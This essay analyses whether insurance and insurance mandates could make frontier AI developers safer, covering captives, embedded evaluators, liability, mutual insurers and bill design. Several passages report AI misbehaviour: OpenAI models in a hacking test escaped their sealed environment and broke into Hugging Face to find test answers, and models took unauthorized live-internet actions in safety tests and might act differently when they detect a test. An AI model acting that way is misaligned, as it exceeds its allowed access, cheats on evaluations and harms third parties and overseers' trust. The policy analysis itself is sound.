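A developer that dislikes an insurer's demands can pay for its own losses, either openly or through a captive, an insurance company owned by the firm it insures. According to CSIS, Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. Captives are also spreading elsewhere in the industry, though *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (Naik, 2026) describes their use for physical risks at data centers rather than harm to the public.

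Captives can save money and sometimes pass part of the risk to outside insurers. But a captive that keeps all the risk provides no independent check, because its inspectors work for the company they inspect. Trout writes that such captives sacrifice nearly all of insurance's potential to govern the industry.

Maywood had to close its police department after losing its insurance. A developer with $131 billion could ignore the threat of losing cover, unless the law or its business customers required it to buy insurance from an outside company. Governments can require such insurance more easily than they can change what insurers know about AI, so the next two conditions are a harder test.

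### What an outsider can see

Some facts about a developer are easy to check, including how much computing power it uses, how many customers it has, and whether it has published a model's weights. These mostly measure how much risky activity the developer engages in, and are less informative about how careful it is. Similarly, a cyber insurer can't tell how careful a company is from its revenue.

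An insurer needs people inside a company to judge how careful it is. EconoFact, a website that explains economic policy, notes that assessing cyber risk can take deep technical expertise and intrusive access to a firm's systems, and draws a parallel with AI. Directors and officers insurers never got such access, and LaCroix doubted that boards would grant it.

Two developers did grant such access in the autumn of 2026, though to evaluators and not to insurers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access much like its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions from their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had made agreements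 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access is therefore possible. The evaluators can also publish their findings, whereas in the investigations that cyber insurers pay for, lawyers often stop the investigators from writing anything down. An insurer might find the same access harder to get, because a developer would worry that anything it revealed could raise its premium, void its policy or help someone sue.

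Even skilled evaluators may not learn enough. On October 20, METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. But it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

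METR agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. Limited capabilities are an awkward reason for an insurer to charge a low premium, because developers are working hard to remove those limits, and the insurer would have to assess the risk again each time a more capable model appeared.

The review covers the situation in July, three months before Anthropic announced the new access, so METR's embedded staff may yet do better. It also shows that outsiders can find things that matter for pricing, such as weak monitoring. An insurer could charge more for this weakness, or require the developer to fix it, without knowing the exact chance of a catastrophe.

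A June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which CSIS quotes, found that insurers could not evaluate frontier models at all and were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk." Developers restrict access to some of the most capable models, and the public tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish good models from one another.

### Whether insurers would know what to require

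Schwarcz and Wolff argue that there is little consensus on how to make AI systems safer, beyond broad ideas such as audits, transparency, testing and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. These measures help find problems but don't fix them, whereas a fire insurer could demand sprinklers, which put fires out. METR's reluctance to credit Anthropic's safeguards suggests that AI has few equivalents to sprinklers for the most serious risks.

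Some narrower dangers meet the conditions better. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a sealed environment, but they found an unknown flaw in the software that contained them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to the test. CSIS reports that they touched no customer data. An insurer could respond to an incident like this much as it would to a burst boiler, by requiring a second barrier and an outside check before anyone runs such a test again.

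Insurers could also learn from tests before an accident happens. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. Trout points out that testing an AI system is far cheaper than testing a nuclear plant. Factory insurers learned about sprinklers by lighting fires under them. A good test result is less reassuring for an AI model, because the model might detect the test and behave differently in real use, which a sprinkler cannot do.

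Insurers would learn something about everyday harm from actual losses. Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures in the CSIS study. The losses it lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. With enough cases, an insurer could work out what a typical copyright or defamation claim costs, but it could not use those cases to estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon.

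Waiting for large accidents would take too long. If five developers each had a 2% chance a year of a billion-dollar accident, their insurer would expect one every ten years. By then the models would have changed many times. Mowshowitz mentions three successive versions of Anthropic's Opus model in explaining one slow quarter at the company.

Insurers could instead study disasters that have not happened. Under the American government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, insurers estimate what they would lose in an imagined attack, such as a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Insurers would learn how much they stand to lose, which might persuade them to take the danger seriously. They would still have to find out how likely each disaster was and which precautions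 would prevent it.

### Who has to pay for the harm

An insurer has a reason to prevent harm only if its customer would have to pay for it. In October 2026 the law was still unsettled on whether AI developers would have to pay. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that senior figures around the Trump administration preferred to rely on existing liability law instead of new safety rules, but legal experts doubted that it was strong enough. Few precedents established how careful a developer had to be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and the business that used its model.

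OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. Other developers offer similar terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) that have no limit.

A contract cannot settle what a developer owes to parties outside it. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when the models broke in. It asked OpenAI for a full record of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power to help the wider community defend itself. As of the CSIS study, OpenAI had not agreed.

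Unclear liability also makes lawyers a better investment for the insurer. Suppose an insurer fully covers a developer whose model may cause an accident with $1 billion of harm, and there is a 30% chance that a court would make the developer pay. If the accident happens, the insurer's expected cost is $300 million. A safeguard that halves the chance of the accident would halve the insurer's overall expected cost, but so would lawyers who cut the chance of losing in court to 15%. If the developer clearly had to pay, the safeguard would be worth more than three times as much to the insurer, and the lawyers would be worth very little.

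Trout wants the law to hold developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of negligence. His precedent is workers' compensation, which from the 1910s made American employers pay for injuries at work. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and safety rules also changed during those years, so insurers can't be credited with all of the decline, but it is consistent with the idea that insurers concentrate on prevention when they can't argue about blame.

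### Whether developers want supervision

Directors and officers insurers' customers mostly wanted to be left alone, but some AI developers at least say they want outside checks. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, reports that in November Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI. The agreements with evaluators are better evidence than such statements, because they let outsiders publish things a developer might prefer to hide.

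This willingness has limits. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but that other steps to control the pace of development must apply to the whole industry. LaCroix described a similar problem among insurers, none of which could impose conditions unless all of them did. A developer might welcome an insurer's demands if every rival faced them, but otherwise switch insurers.

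Mowshowitz also says that Anthropic's founders will largely control the company through a special share. Anthropic should therefore be more willing to buy supervision from an insurer than a company whose managers own a fraction of a percent, since its founders' wealth depends on whether the company survives. But Trout lists founders' overconfidence among the reasons developers take too many risks. A founder who is sure the models are safe will see an inspector as a waste of time, and outside shareholders could do little about it.

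### Where the comparison with directors and officers insurance breaks down

Shareholders bring most of the claims under directors and officers policies, while an AI accident could injure people who have no connection with the developer. AI insurance could therefore do more good, because shareholders can protect themselves by spreading their money over many companies and selling shares in a badly run one, but strangers cannot protect themselves from an AI model in either way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No directors and officers insurer has had to consider harm to humanity as a whole.

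The same difference makes voluntary insurance less likely to work. Managers already choose directors and officers policies under which the insurer doesn't supervise them, even though shareholders would benefit from supervision. With AI, most of the benefit would go to people other than managers and shareholders, and those people have no part in choosing the insurer. The market would therefore probably produce even less supervision of AI developers than of corporate boards, which supports the advocates' case for a legal requirement.

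Strangers may also find it harder to make a claim. When a company's share price collapses after a scandal, investors know that they have lost money, and specialist lawyers compete to represent them. Schwarcz and Wolff note that if a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. The developer's insurer would then pay nothing, so it would have no reason to prevent further attacks.

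Most shareholder suits settle within the policy limit, so a directors and officers insurer's costs are a poor measure of how much harm the managers did. Physical injuries and damaged computers are easier to count, so an AI insurer's costs should track the harm more closely when accidents are moderate. This advantage disappears once the damage exceeds the policy limit, and AI accidents could exceed it by much more than any accounting fraud.

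The most hopeful difference is that some dangers in AI have technical causes, so an engineer may be able to find a remedy, test it and apply it at every developer. The insurers' crash tests worked this way. Directors and officers insurers, by contrast, were trying to predict honesty and judgment, and LaCroix came to doubt that anyone knew which measures would prevent lawsuits.

This advantage is smaller than it looks, because a technical remedy still depends on managers. They decide how long to test a model, whether to listen to an employee who objects, and whether to release the model when a rival has just released one. An insurer could require a test and confirm that the company ran it, just as a police insurer can confirm that a department has a use-of-force policy on file. But it would struggle to find out whether a bad result would have stopped the release.

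There are also only a few frontier developers, while directors and officers underwriters had to assess many companies quickly. An AI insurer could assign a permanent team to each customer, but it could not spread its risk over thousands of customers or learn much by comparing them. It might also hesitate to be strict, because losing one customer would mean losing a large share of its business.

### Schwarcz and Wolff's pessimism and Trout's reply

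The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, has published both the main case against relying on insurers to make AI safer and the main reply, without endorsing either. Schwarcz and Wolff wrote the first in October 2025, and Trout's reply, originally written for the website Lawfare, followed in January 2026.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to cope with self-driving cars, because crashes are public and frequent enough to produce good data. They doubt that insurers would cope as well with chatbots, AI agents and the more speculative catastrophes. Companies often do not have to report incidents with these systems, and the systems change so quickly that old incidents may be a poor guide to new ones. Insurers would also face the same obstacles to inspection as in cyber insurance.

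Schwarcz and Wolff also expect the largest risks to get the least attention. Because so many businesses depend on a few models, insurers will be wary of selling large policies, and some companies may then ignore catastrophes that nobody will insure. They conclude that insurers will help developers limit their liability, perhaps by sending lawyers or requiring safeguards that look good in court, without making most AI systems safer. They would rather have governments require developers to report their risks and incidents, as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act does. They admit that regulators don't know which safeguards work either, but think reporting would help everyone find out.

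Trout replies that the lack of past losses is a distraction, since every new risk starts without them. He takes the speed of change more seriously, and proposes that insurers test models continually and require a strong minimum standard before they sell a policy, as cyber insurers eventually did with multi-factor authentication. He also expects that premiums based only on the scale of deployment would discourage developers from expanding too fast.

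Trout argues that catastrophic risk can instead give insurers a reason to prevent losses, because they cannot make a huge, rare loss manageable by spreading it over many customers. An insurer that has knowingly accepted a large share of such a loss has to study the danger and work to prevent it. His best example is nuclear power. By the 1970s, with very little experience to go on, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout says that the insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right and the government's did not.

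The nuclear estimate is good evidence that insurers can price a risk without decades of claims. It is less useful for judging whether they can discipline a particular company, because an accurate industry average does not identify the dangerous plant, just as it did not identify the careless company in cyber insurance. Reactors also stayed in service for decades with much the same design, which gave inspectors time to learn.

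Trout and his critics both want mandatory disclosure, and they agree that without government help, insurers will exclude AI catastrophes and the largest developers will insure themselves. The exclusions filed in 2026 and the developers' interest in captives are consistent with that prediction. They disagree about what insurers would do if the law gave them a large stake and customers who could not leave. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to repeat the history of cyber insurance, while Trout expects something closer to nuclear power insurance.

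Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger case about the current market, since insurers hold little of the risk and developers can do without them. Their case is weaker about what a well-designed law could achieve, because cyber insurers never had the stake or access that such a law could give. But a law can force a developer to buy insurance and give insurers access much sooner than it can produce a reliable test for a dangerous model. METR had skilled staff and some unpublished evidence, and it still could not be confident that it would notice if the risk were higher.

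## Judging or drafting an insurance mandate for AI developers

As of early December 2026, no country or American state appears to require a company to carry liability insurance because it develops frontier AI models. A few laws cover particular uses of AI. For example, California requires companies that test self-driving cars to prove they could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own money.

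State laws on frontier developers mostly require information. According to CSIS, Illinois and New York now require outside audits, and Illinois makes developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. In July 2027, Connecticut will begin a voluntary pilot in which it licenses up to five "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check AI systems against goals set by the state.

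In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits of the largest developers, and Weil says an amendment could add an insurance requirement. Other proposals would increase what developers might owe without making them insure it. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senate negotiators were also debating whether to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products (Rozen 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*).

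In 2020, the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI. The liability directive the European Commission proposed in 2022 did not require it, and the Commission withdrew the directive in 2025.

Compulsory insurance for frontier developers is still a proposal from researchers. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for a mandate modeled on the one for nuclear power. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025) proposes required private insurance, a shared industry pool above it, and federal reinsurance above that.

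### When compulsion makes sense

Michael Faure and Shu Li applied the economics of compulsory insurance to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* (2022). By this reasoning, the case for a mandate is strongest when firms could cause more harm than they can pay for, or when they underestimate the danger. The case is weaker if insurers cannot control moral hazard, if too few of them compete, or if nobody will sell the cover. A mandate may then make firms less careful, or let insurers decide which firms stay in business.

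Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions. Overconfidence and very large possible losses favor a mandate, although the richest developers could pay for a moderate disaster themselves. It is doubtful whether insurers can judge how careful a developer is, and cover is scarce.

A mandate also needs liability behind it. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025), a set of comments on a draft report about frontier AI, argues that compulsory insurance stops tracking risk if developers don't have to pay for the harm they cause.

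### Trout's two designs

Trout compares a mandate that he expects to achieve little with one that he thinks could work.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
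| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | None for the named catastrophes, such as a failure of critical infrastructure |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including a developer's own captive | Financially strong insurers, but no captive with a single owner |
| What Trout expects | Insurers compete to sell it, and the largest developers insure themselves | Ordinary insurers cannot supply it, so a specialized insurer has to form |

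The broad mandate would reproduce much of the directors and officers insurance market. Insurers would compete for customers with low prices, wait to learn about the risk from claims, and have too little at stake in any one developer to study it closely. The narrow design avoids those problems but creates others.

### Who must insure, and for which harms

A mandate that covers only a few developers would let the insurer study each one closely, which directors and officers underwriters rarely had time to do. But a dangerous developer just below the threshold would not be covered. The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but a new company could raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sold anything.

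Trout would limit the mandate to catastrophes because he thinks the market already disciplines developers for smaller accidents. Weil would aim it at what he calls the "insurable layer", the harms that are reasonably likely and that private capital can pay for. He argues that precautions against these harms also help prevent catastrophes. Weak containment let OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, a moderate incident, and better containment would also help prevent a far worse one.

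An insurer would learn more under Weil's version because it would see more claims, while Trout's would focus the insurer on the accidents that matter most. Either version should cover harm to people outside the company, which directors and officers insurance mostly leaves out.

The law also has to define an accident. A reactor meltdown is easy to recognize, but one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses. If the law treats those losses as a single event, the insurer pays one policy limit, but if it treats them as thousands of events, no insurer could know how much it might owe. CSIS cites Merck's dispute over the NotPetya attack, in which insurers argued for years about whether the attack counted as an act of war.

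### Limits and exclusions

A high coverage limit gives the insurer more reason to prevent accidents. In the directors and officers market, each insurer in a tower (a stack of policies covering one company) often holds too small a share to justify paying for inspections. A single insurer with $2 billion at stake in each developer would have a much stronger motive, but the cover would be expensive and hard to find.

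Legal fees should not count toward a policy's limit. They do under directors and officers policies, so a long defense can use up the money meant for a settlement. If a developer with $2 billion of cover spent $400 million on lawyers, its victims could collect only $1.6 billion from the policy. Paying legal fees separately protects victims, although the insurer has to charge for the open-ended cost.

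Exclusions are harder to get right. An insurer that can exclude biological or infrastructure disasters has no reason to prevent them. CSIS also criticizes W. R. Berkley's exclusion for applying to any "actual or alleged use" of AI, because a business could lose its cover over an accusation alone. A mandate could forbid both kinds of exclusion, but the insurer would then charge more or decline to sell.

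An insurance mandate needs a separate rule for deliberate misconduct. Directors and officers policies exclude fraud, but settlements usually keep the exclusion from applying. A stricter exclusion for AI developers would leave the victims of the worst offenders with no insurance payout. The law could instead require the insurer to pay victims and let it recover the money from a developer that lied to it or broke its safety conditions, as compulsory car insurance in Britain does in some cases. This arrangement protects victims, but it disciplines a developer only if the developer still has money for the insurer to recover.

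### Insurers and retentions

Managers choose their own directors and officers insurer and tend to avoid one that demands much of them. A developer would have even more control over a captive, which is an insurer it owns. Trout would therefore reject captives with a single owner. Trout would also accept only insurers with a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best, to stop weak insurers from winning customers with premiums too low to cover a disaster.

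A mandate needs to define "captive" carefully. Trout and colleagues describe the mutual they favor as a "group captive" because its customers own it together. A law that banned all captives would therefore also ban the mutual, but allowing every group captive might let a developer form one with a tiny partner and control it completely.

Baker and Griffith considered coinsurance for directors and officers insurance, under which a company would have to pay a percentage of every settlement itself. The amount it pays would grow with the loss, unlike an ordinary retention, which is fixed. On a $2 billion loss, a developer that must bear the first $100 million pays only that amount, while one that must bear a quarter of the loss pays $500 million.

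Coinsurance works only if the developer has the money to pay its share of a loss and cannot buy a second policy to cover it. It also burdens a small developer more than Google. The payment comes from shareholders, so coinsurance does not affect managers directly, and a bill would need a separate rule about executives' pay.

### Inspection and publication

A mandate should give the insurer a right to inspect the developer after selling the policy, since directors and officers insurers neither have this right nor ask for it. An insurance bill could borrow wording from the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act. The draft gives auditors timely access to unredacted material, with protection for trade secrets, and lets the government order another audit after a serious incident or a major change to a model.

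The developer's lawyers will worry that victims could use an inspector's report in court. In cyber insurance, the same worry led many lawyers to stop investigators from writing reports at all. Trout and colleagues want insurers to ask for a structured report on what went wrong before they settle a major claim. That would get the report written, but victims might have to wait for their money if the developer delayed the report. A law could avoid this by requiring the developer to provide the report regardless of the claim and fining it for each day the report was late.

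The main reform that Baker and Griffith proposed was to publish information about premiums, policy terms and settlements. This would inform investors and let researchers check whether insurance was weakening the effect of lawsuits.

Publishing premiums could be more useful for AI than for directors and officers insurance, because the people at risk from AI are mostly not investors. If an insurer raised a developer's premium from 6% to 9% of the policy limit after a new training run, regulators and business customers would have a reason to ask why. But premiums also move with the insurance market, so the insurer would have to publish its charge for safety separately.

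Weil goes further and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones. This would discourage an insurer from approving a developer it had hardly examined. But it might also encourage insurers to write vague assessments that nobody could prove false, so the law would need to specify what an assessment must contain.

### Why ordinary insurers might not sell the cover

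Based on conversations with insurers about the narrow mandate, Trout expects that a few large companies might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. He doesn't expect insurers to supply cover much above $500 million. No one has tested these estimates by trying to buy such a policy under a mandate.

A premium of 6% to 10% of the limit would be far above the 0.05% to 0.5% that Trout reports as typical for cyber insurance. If the premium covered only total losses, it would imply that the insurer expected to lose the whole limit once every 10 to 17 years. Much of the price is probably a charge for uncertainty about the risk.

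If the law requires $2 billion of cover and nobody sells it, developers have to stop work, which Trout wants to avoid. He suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to impose a joint underwriting association if they don't. Such an association is a pool in which insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone, and the government can make them join.

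The compulsory pool would solve one problem of the directors and officers tower, because it could employ one team of inspectors for all its insurers, even if there were twenty and each held only 5% of a policy. Trout expects the pool to charge more than a mutual and spend less on prevention. Insurers that a government forces into a business also have good reason to lobby for the narrowest possible cover.

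Either body would probably be the only seller. Trout counts this as an advantage, because no rival could take a customer after the insurer had paid to make that customer safer. He cites research on Swiss building insurance that found monopoly insurers spent more on prevention. Similarly, according to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, fireproofing one house also protects its neighbors, so an insurer that covers the whole street gains from all of that protection.

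However, Faure warns against having a single seller. It could overcharge customers or refuse them unfairly, and they could not go elsewhere. A law that creates such an insurer has to regulate its prices and give developers somewhere to appeal.

### A mutual owned by the developers

The most recent argument for a mutual is *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026), which the website Lawfare published in September. The proposed mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. The article argues that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to manage the risk, and that most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

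All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which Dattani helped to found. The company sells the kind of standards and audits that a mutual would need, so Dattani could profit if the idea succeeds. He also knows the subject well. Fortune (2025) reports that he was previously a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, where he led work on insurance, and chief operating officer of METR.

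Suppose five developers form a mutual, each with $2 billion of cover, and agree to divide any loss equally. If one of them causes a $2 billion accident, each pays $400 million. Every member therefore has a financial reason to make sure that its rivals are careful. But the member that caused the accident bears only a fifth of the loss, so unless inspections or premiums that vary by member make up for this, it has less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance and could pay in full.

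The main danger is that members are too lenient with one another. An engineer who criticizes a competitor this month may face that competitor's engineers next month. All five also want low premiums, and none pays for harm above the limit. Trout and colleagues say a mutual can be independent enough of any single member to act as a check on the industry, but that independence would not protect the public from a weakness that every member shares.

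Negligence law could make this worse. Trout observes that courts tend to judge a company's care against normal practice in its industry. A monopoly insurer might therefore push careless members up to normal practice but avoid research showing that everybody should do more, since a higher standard would expose all of them to lawsuits. A mutual insurer owned by five developers who set the normal practice would have the same incentive. Strict liability would remove it, because a developer would pay whether or not it had followed normal practice.

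The nuclear operators' mutual is a hopeful precedent, but many of its members ran local utilities that did not compete for the same customers. AI developers do compete, so they may hide technical secrets from one another or use an inspection to hold back a rival's model. Trout writes that nearly all the prominent successes of insurers as regulators involve mutuals, but investors owned the boiler insurer, and commercial insurers covered Michigan's fuel tanks.

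A law could reduce the risk that members are too lenient with one another by requiring directors from outside the industry, inspection reports to a regulator, and an outside reinsurer that carries part of every loss. The reinsurer would lose money if the members were too lenient. These safeguards would also reduce the members' control, and that control is part of what would persuade them to join voluntarily.

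### How strong the price signal would be

A policy with a $300 million limit, the amount of coverage OpenAI reportedly had in 2025, would cost $18 million to $30 million a year at Trout's rates. Baker and Griffith heard of discounts of up to 15% for good governance in directors and officers insurance. If an AI insurer offered the same discount for good safety practices, the developer would save $2.7 million to $4.5 million a year.

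If Anthropic spread its roughly $800 billion commitment to computing power evenly over ten years, it would spend about $9 million an hour, so the discount would pay for 18 to 30 minutes of computing.

Comparing the discount with the profit from an early release matters more. If a new model earns its developer $10 million a day in profit until a rival's model replaces it, delaying the release for an extra week of safety tests costs $70 million. The discount would cover the profit lost in 6 to 11 hours of delay, and even a free policy would save the developer less than it loses in that week.

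At a limit of $2 billion and the same rates, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million and the discount would be $18 million to $30 million, enough to pay for two or three days of delay. Trout doubts that insurers would sell this much cover, so the actual premium and discount could both be higher.

But a larger limit also protects the developer from more of its own losses. Suppose the developer has a 4% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident, and extra testing would halve that chance. The table shows how much the testing would save the developer each year, counting both the discount and the losses it would otherwise pay itself. "No other money" means victims could collect nothing beyond the insurance.

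| Insurance | Yearly saving if the developer can pay ($ million) | Yearly saving if it has no other money ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 |
| $300 million limit, 15% discount | 37 to 39 | 3 to 5 |
| $2 billion limit, 15% discount | 18 to 30 | 18 to 30 |
| $500 million retention, $1.5 billion of cover above it, 15% discount | 24 to 33 | 14 to 23 |
| $2 billion limit, premium that follows the risk exactly | 40 | 40 |

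If a developer can pay, the $2 billion policy with a 15% discount weakens its reason to test, though the retention restores some of that reason. The large policy is a great improvement for a developer that could not pay, but the retention is worthless in that case because the developer has no money to lose. A bill that sets one limit and one retention for every developer will therefore suit some of them badly.

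The table also assumes that developers judge the risk correctly. If a founder thinks the chance of an accident is close to zero, the threat of paying for one has little effect, but the founder would still have to pay an insurance premium every year. A mandate might then improve the conduct of a rich developer too, even with a modest discount.

The power to refuse cover would matter far more than the discount. If a developer could not release a model without insurance, a 30-day refusal would cost it $300 million in the invented example, which is 67 to 111 times the discount on the $300 million policy. This power would work only if the insurer knew which safeguards to demand and the developer could not find another insurer that didn't demand them. The insurer would not need to price the risk exactly.

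An insurer with this power in effect licenses AI models. If it makes a mistake, it can keep a safe model off the market or let a dangerous one through with an official-looking approval. A law that grants the power should specify what evidence the insurer needs to refuse coverage, how quickly it must decide, and who can overrule it.

### What CSIS proposes instead

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS study, wants to make AI easier to insure so that businesses will adopt it faster. He does not propose a mandate. The study recommends licensed private verifiers, a model developed by Fathom, the nonprofit that paid for the study.

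The study makes four proposals.

1. The government's standards institute, NIST, would run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary incidents anonymously, and a law would make them report severe ones in areas such as healthcare.
2. State insurance commissioners would meet with federal officials to decide how broad AI exclusions should be, map what businesses cannot insure, and set a date by which insurers must say whether each policy covers AI.
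3. Congress would prepare a federal backstop for catastrophes, above layers of money from insurers and the industry.
4. Governments would license independent verifiers and speed up work on the standards they use.

Of the proposals, the incident database would do the most to reduce the lack of knowledge that held back directors and officers insurers and cyber insurers. It would help insurers learn what to ask of developers and let researchers count harm separately from insurance claims. It would cost little compared with the others and would be useful even if no mandate passed.

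The backstop could do harm if developers got it for free. Trout and colleagues report evidence that federal terrorism insurance, which they call a subsidy, made its customers less careful. They suggest a government could ask for payments, security measures and openness in return for the backstop. CSIS would use public money only for losses beyond the industry's share, so that developers lose a great deal before taxpayers lose anything.

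The effect of verification on insurers depends on how much legal protection it gives developers. Ohio's House Bill 628 would presume that a verified developer is not liable for the kind of harm it was checked for, unless a victim had clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier. The developer's insurer would then expect to pay for fewer accidents and would have less reason to prevent them. Connecticut's pilot offers developers less protection, giving verification some weight as evidence in court.

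Weil's objection that developers will choose lenient verifiers also applies here. CSIS replies that governments would license the verifiers, that state bills would forbid verifiers' staff to own shares in the companies they check, and that an insurer relying on the result would have its own money at stake. The last point holds only if an insurer is involved, which the CSIS proposals do not require.

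Other proposals address losses too large for any insurer. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues note that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, and that somebody still has to assess the risk before investors will buy them. An article in Lawfare proposes making all frontier developers jointly pay for any catastrophe that bankrupts one of them. This would give them the same reason to watch each other as members of a mutual insurer have, without collecting premiums in advance, but it would also make careful developers pay for reckless ones.

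### Whether a mandate would displace regulation

Politicians might treat compulsory insurance as a reason not to regulate AI directly. Government would then hire fewer experts and be less able to act if the insurers failed. This objection to a mandate is serious because voluntary arrangements are already popular in Washington. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes an October agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a path toward self-regulation, and considers it largely a positive step.

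Trout takes the objection seriously but argues that private and public regulation can support each other. Companies cooperate more readily with a private supervisor when they fear a public one, and insurers have sometimes asked governments to require technologies they had helped develop, such as the airbag. He also considers the worry that insurers would lobby to limit developers' liability. Lawyers for injured people lobby against such limits, and one study of American liability reforms found little sign that insurers had much influence.

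Premiums under a mandate could also pay for a good deal of inspection. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at Trout's rates, they would pay $600 million to $1 billion a year. If insurers spent a tenth of that on inspection, it would come to $60 million to $100 million. By comparison, the discussion draft in Congress would have given $100 million a year to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was to license the auditors.

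But the insurer's inspectors would look for harms that could cost the insurer money. They would have little reason to look for a danger that no court could trace to the developer, or to care whether a disaster cost $10 billion or $10 trillion once losses passed the policy limit. Weil himself wants public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. The government would need its own experts for that, so it would still have to learn about AI under a mandate.

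The greatest risk that insurance will displace regulation comes from a political bargain. The discussion draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. If Congress added an insurance mandate to such a bill, developers might be exempted from state safety rules in return for buying a policy that costs less than they spend on computing in a day.

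### A checklist for reading a bill

1. **Liability.** Does the law say when a developer must pay for harm to strangers? A legal shield elsewhere in the bill can leave the insurer with nothing to prevent.
2. **Coverage.** Does the threshold catch a rich new developer with no revenue, without including every business that uses a chatbot?
3. **Harms.** Does the bill name the catastrophes that a policy must cover, and say whether a fault in one model counts as one event or many?
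4. **Limit.** Is it large enough to make the insurer study the developer, and do legal fees come on top of it?
5. **Exclusions.** Will victims get paid if the developer lied to its insurer, and can the insurer recover the money afterwards?
6. **Insurers.** Can a developer satisfy the law with a captive it controls? If developers may form a mutual, look for outside directors and an outside reinsurer.
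7. **Supply.** What happens if nobody will sell the policy? A bill without an answer may stop development by accident or lead to a hasty exemption.
8. **Retention.** How much of a loss does the developer bear, can it insure that share elsewhere, and will it have the money?
9. **Inspection.** Can the insurer examine the developer during the policy year and before a major release, and must the developer report on what went wrong after an accident?
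10. **Refusal.** Does a developer without cover have to stop, or does it pay a fine and continue? Compare the fine with what the developer earns in a day.
11. **Publication.** Who sees the price, the terms and the insurer's findings? A regulator should get the full version even if the public gets a summary.
12. **Other rules.** Does the bill leave existing safety laws in force, and who watches the risks above the limit?
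13. **Evidence.** Does anyone count incidents independently of insurance claims, starting before the mandate takes effect? Without those figures, nobody will be able to tell whether developers became safer or only harder to sue.
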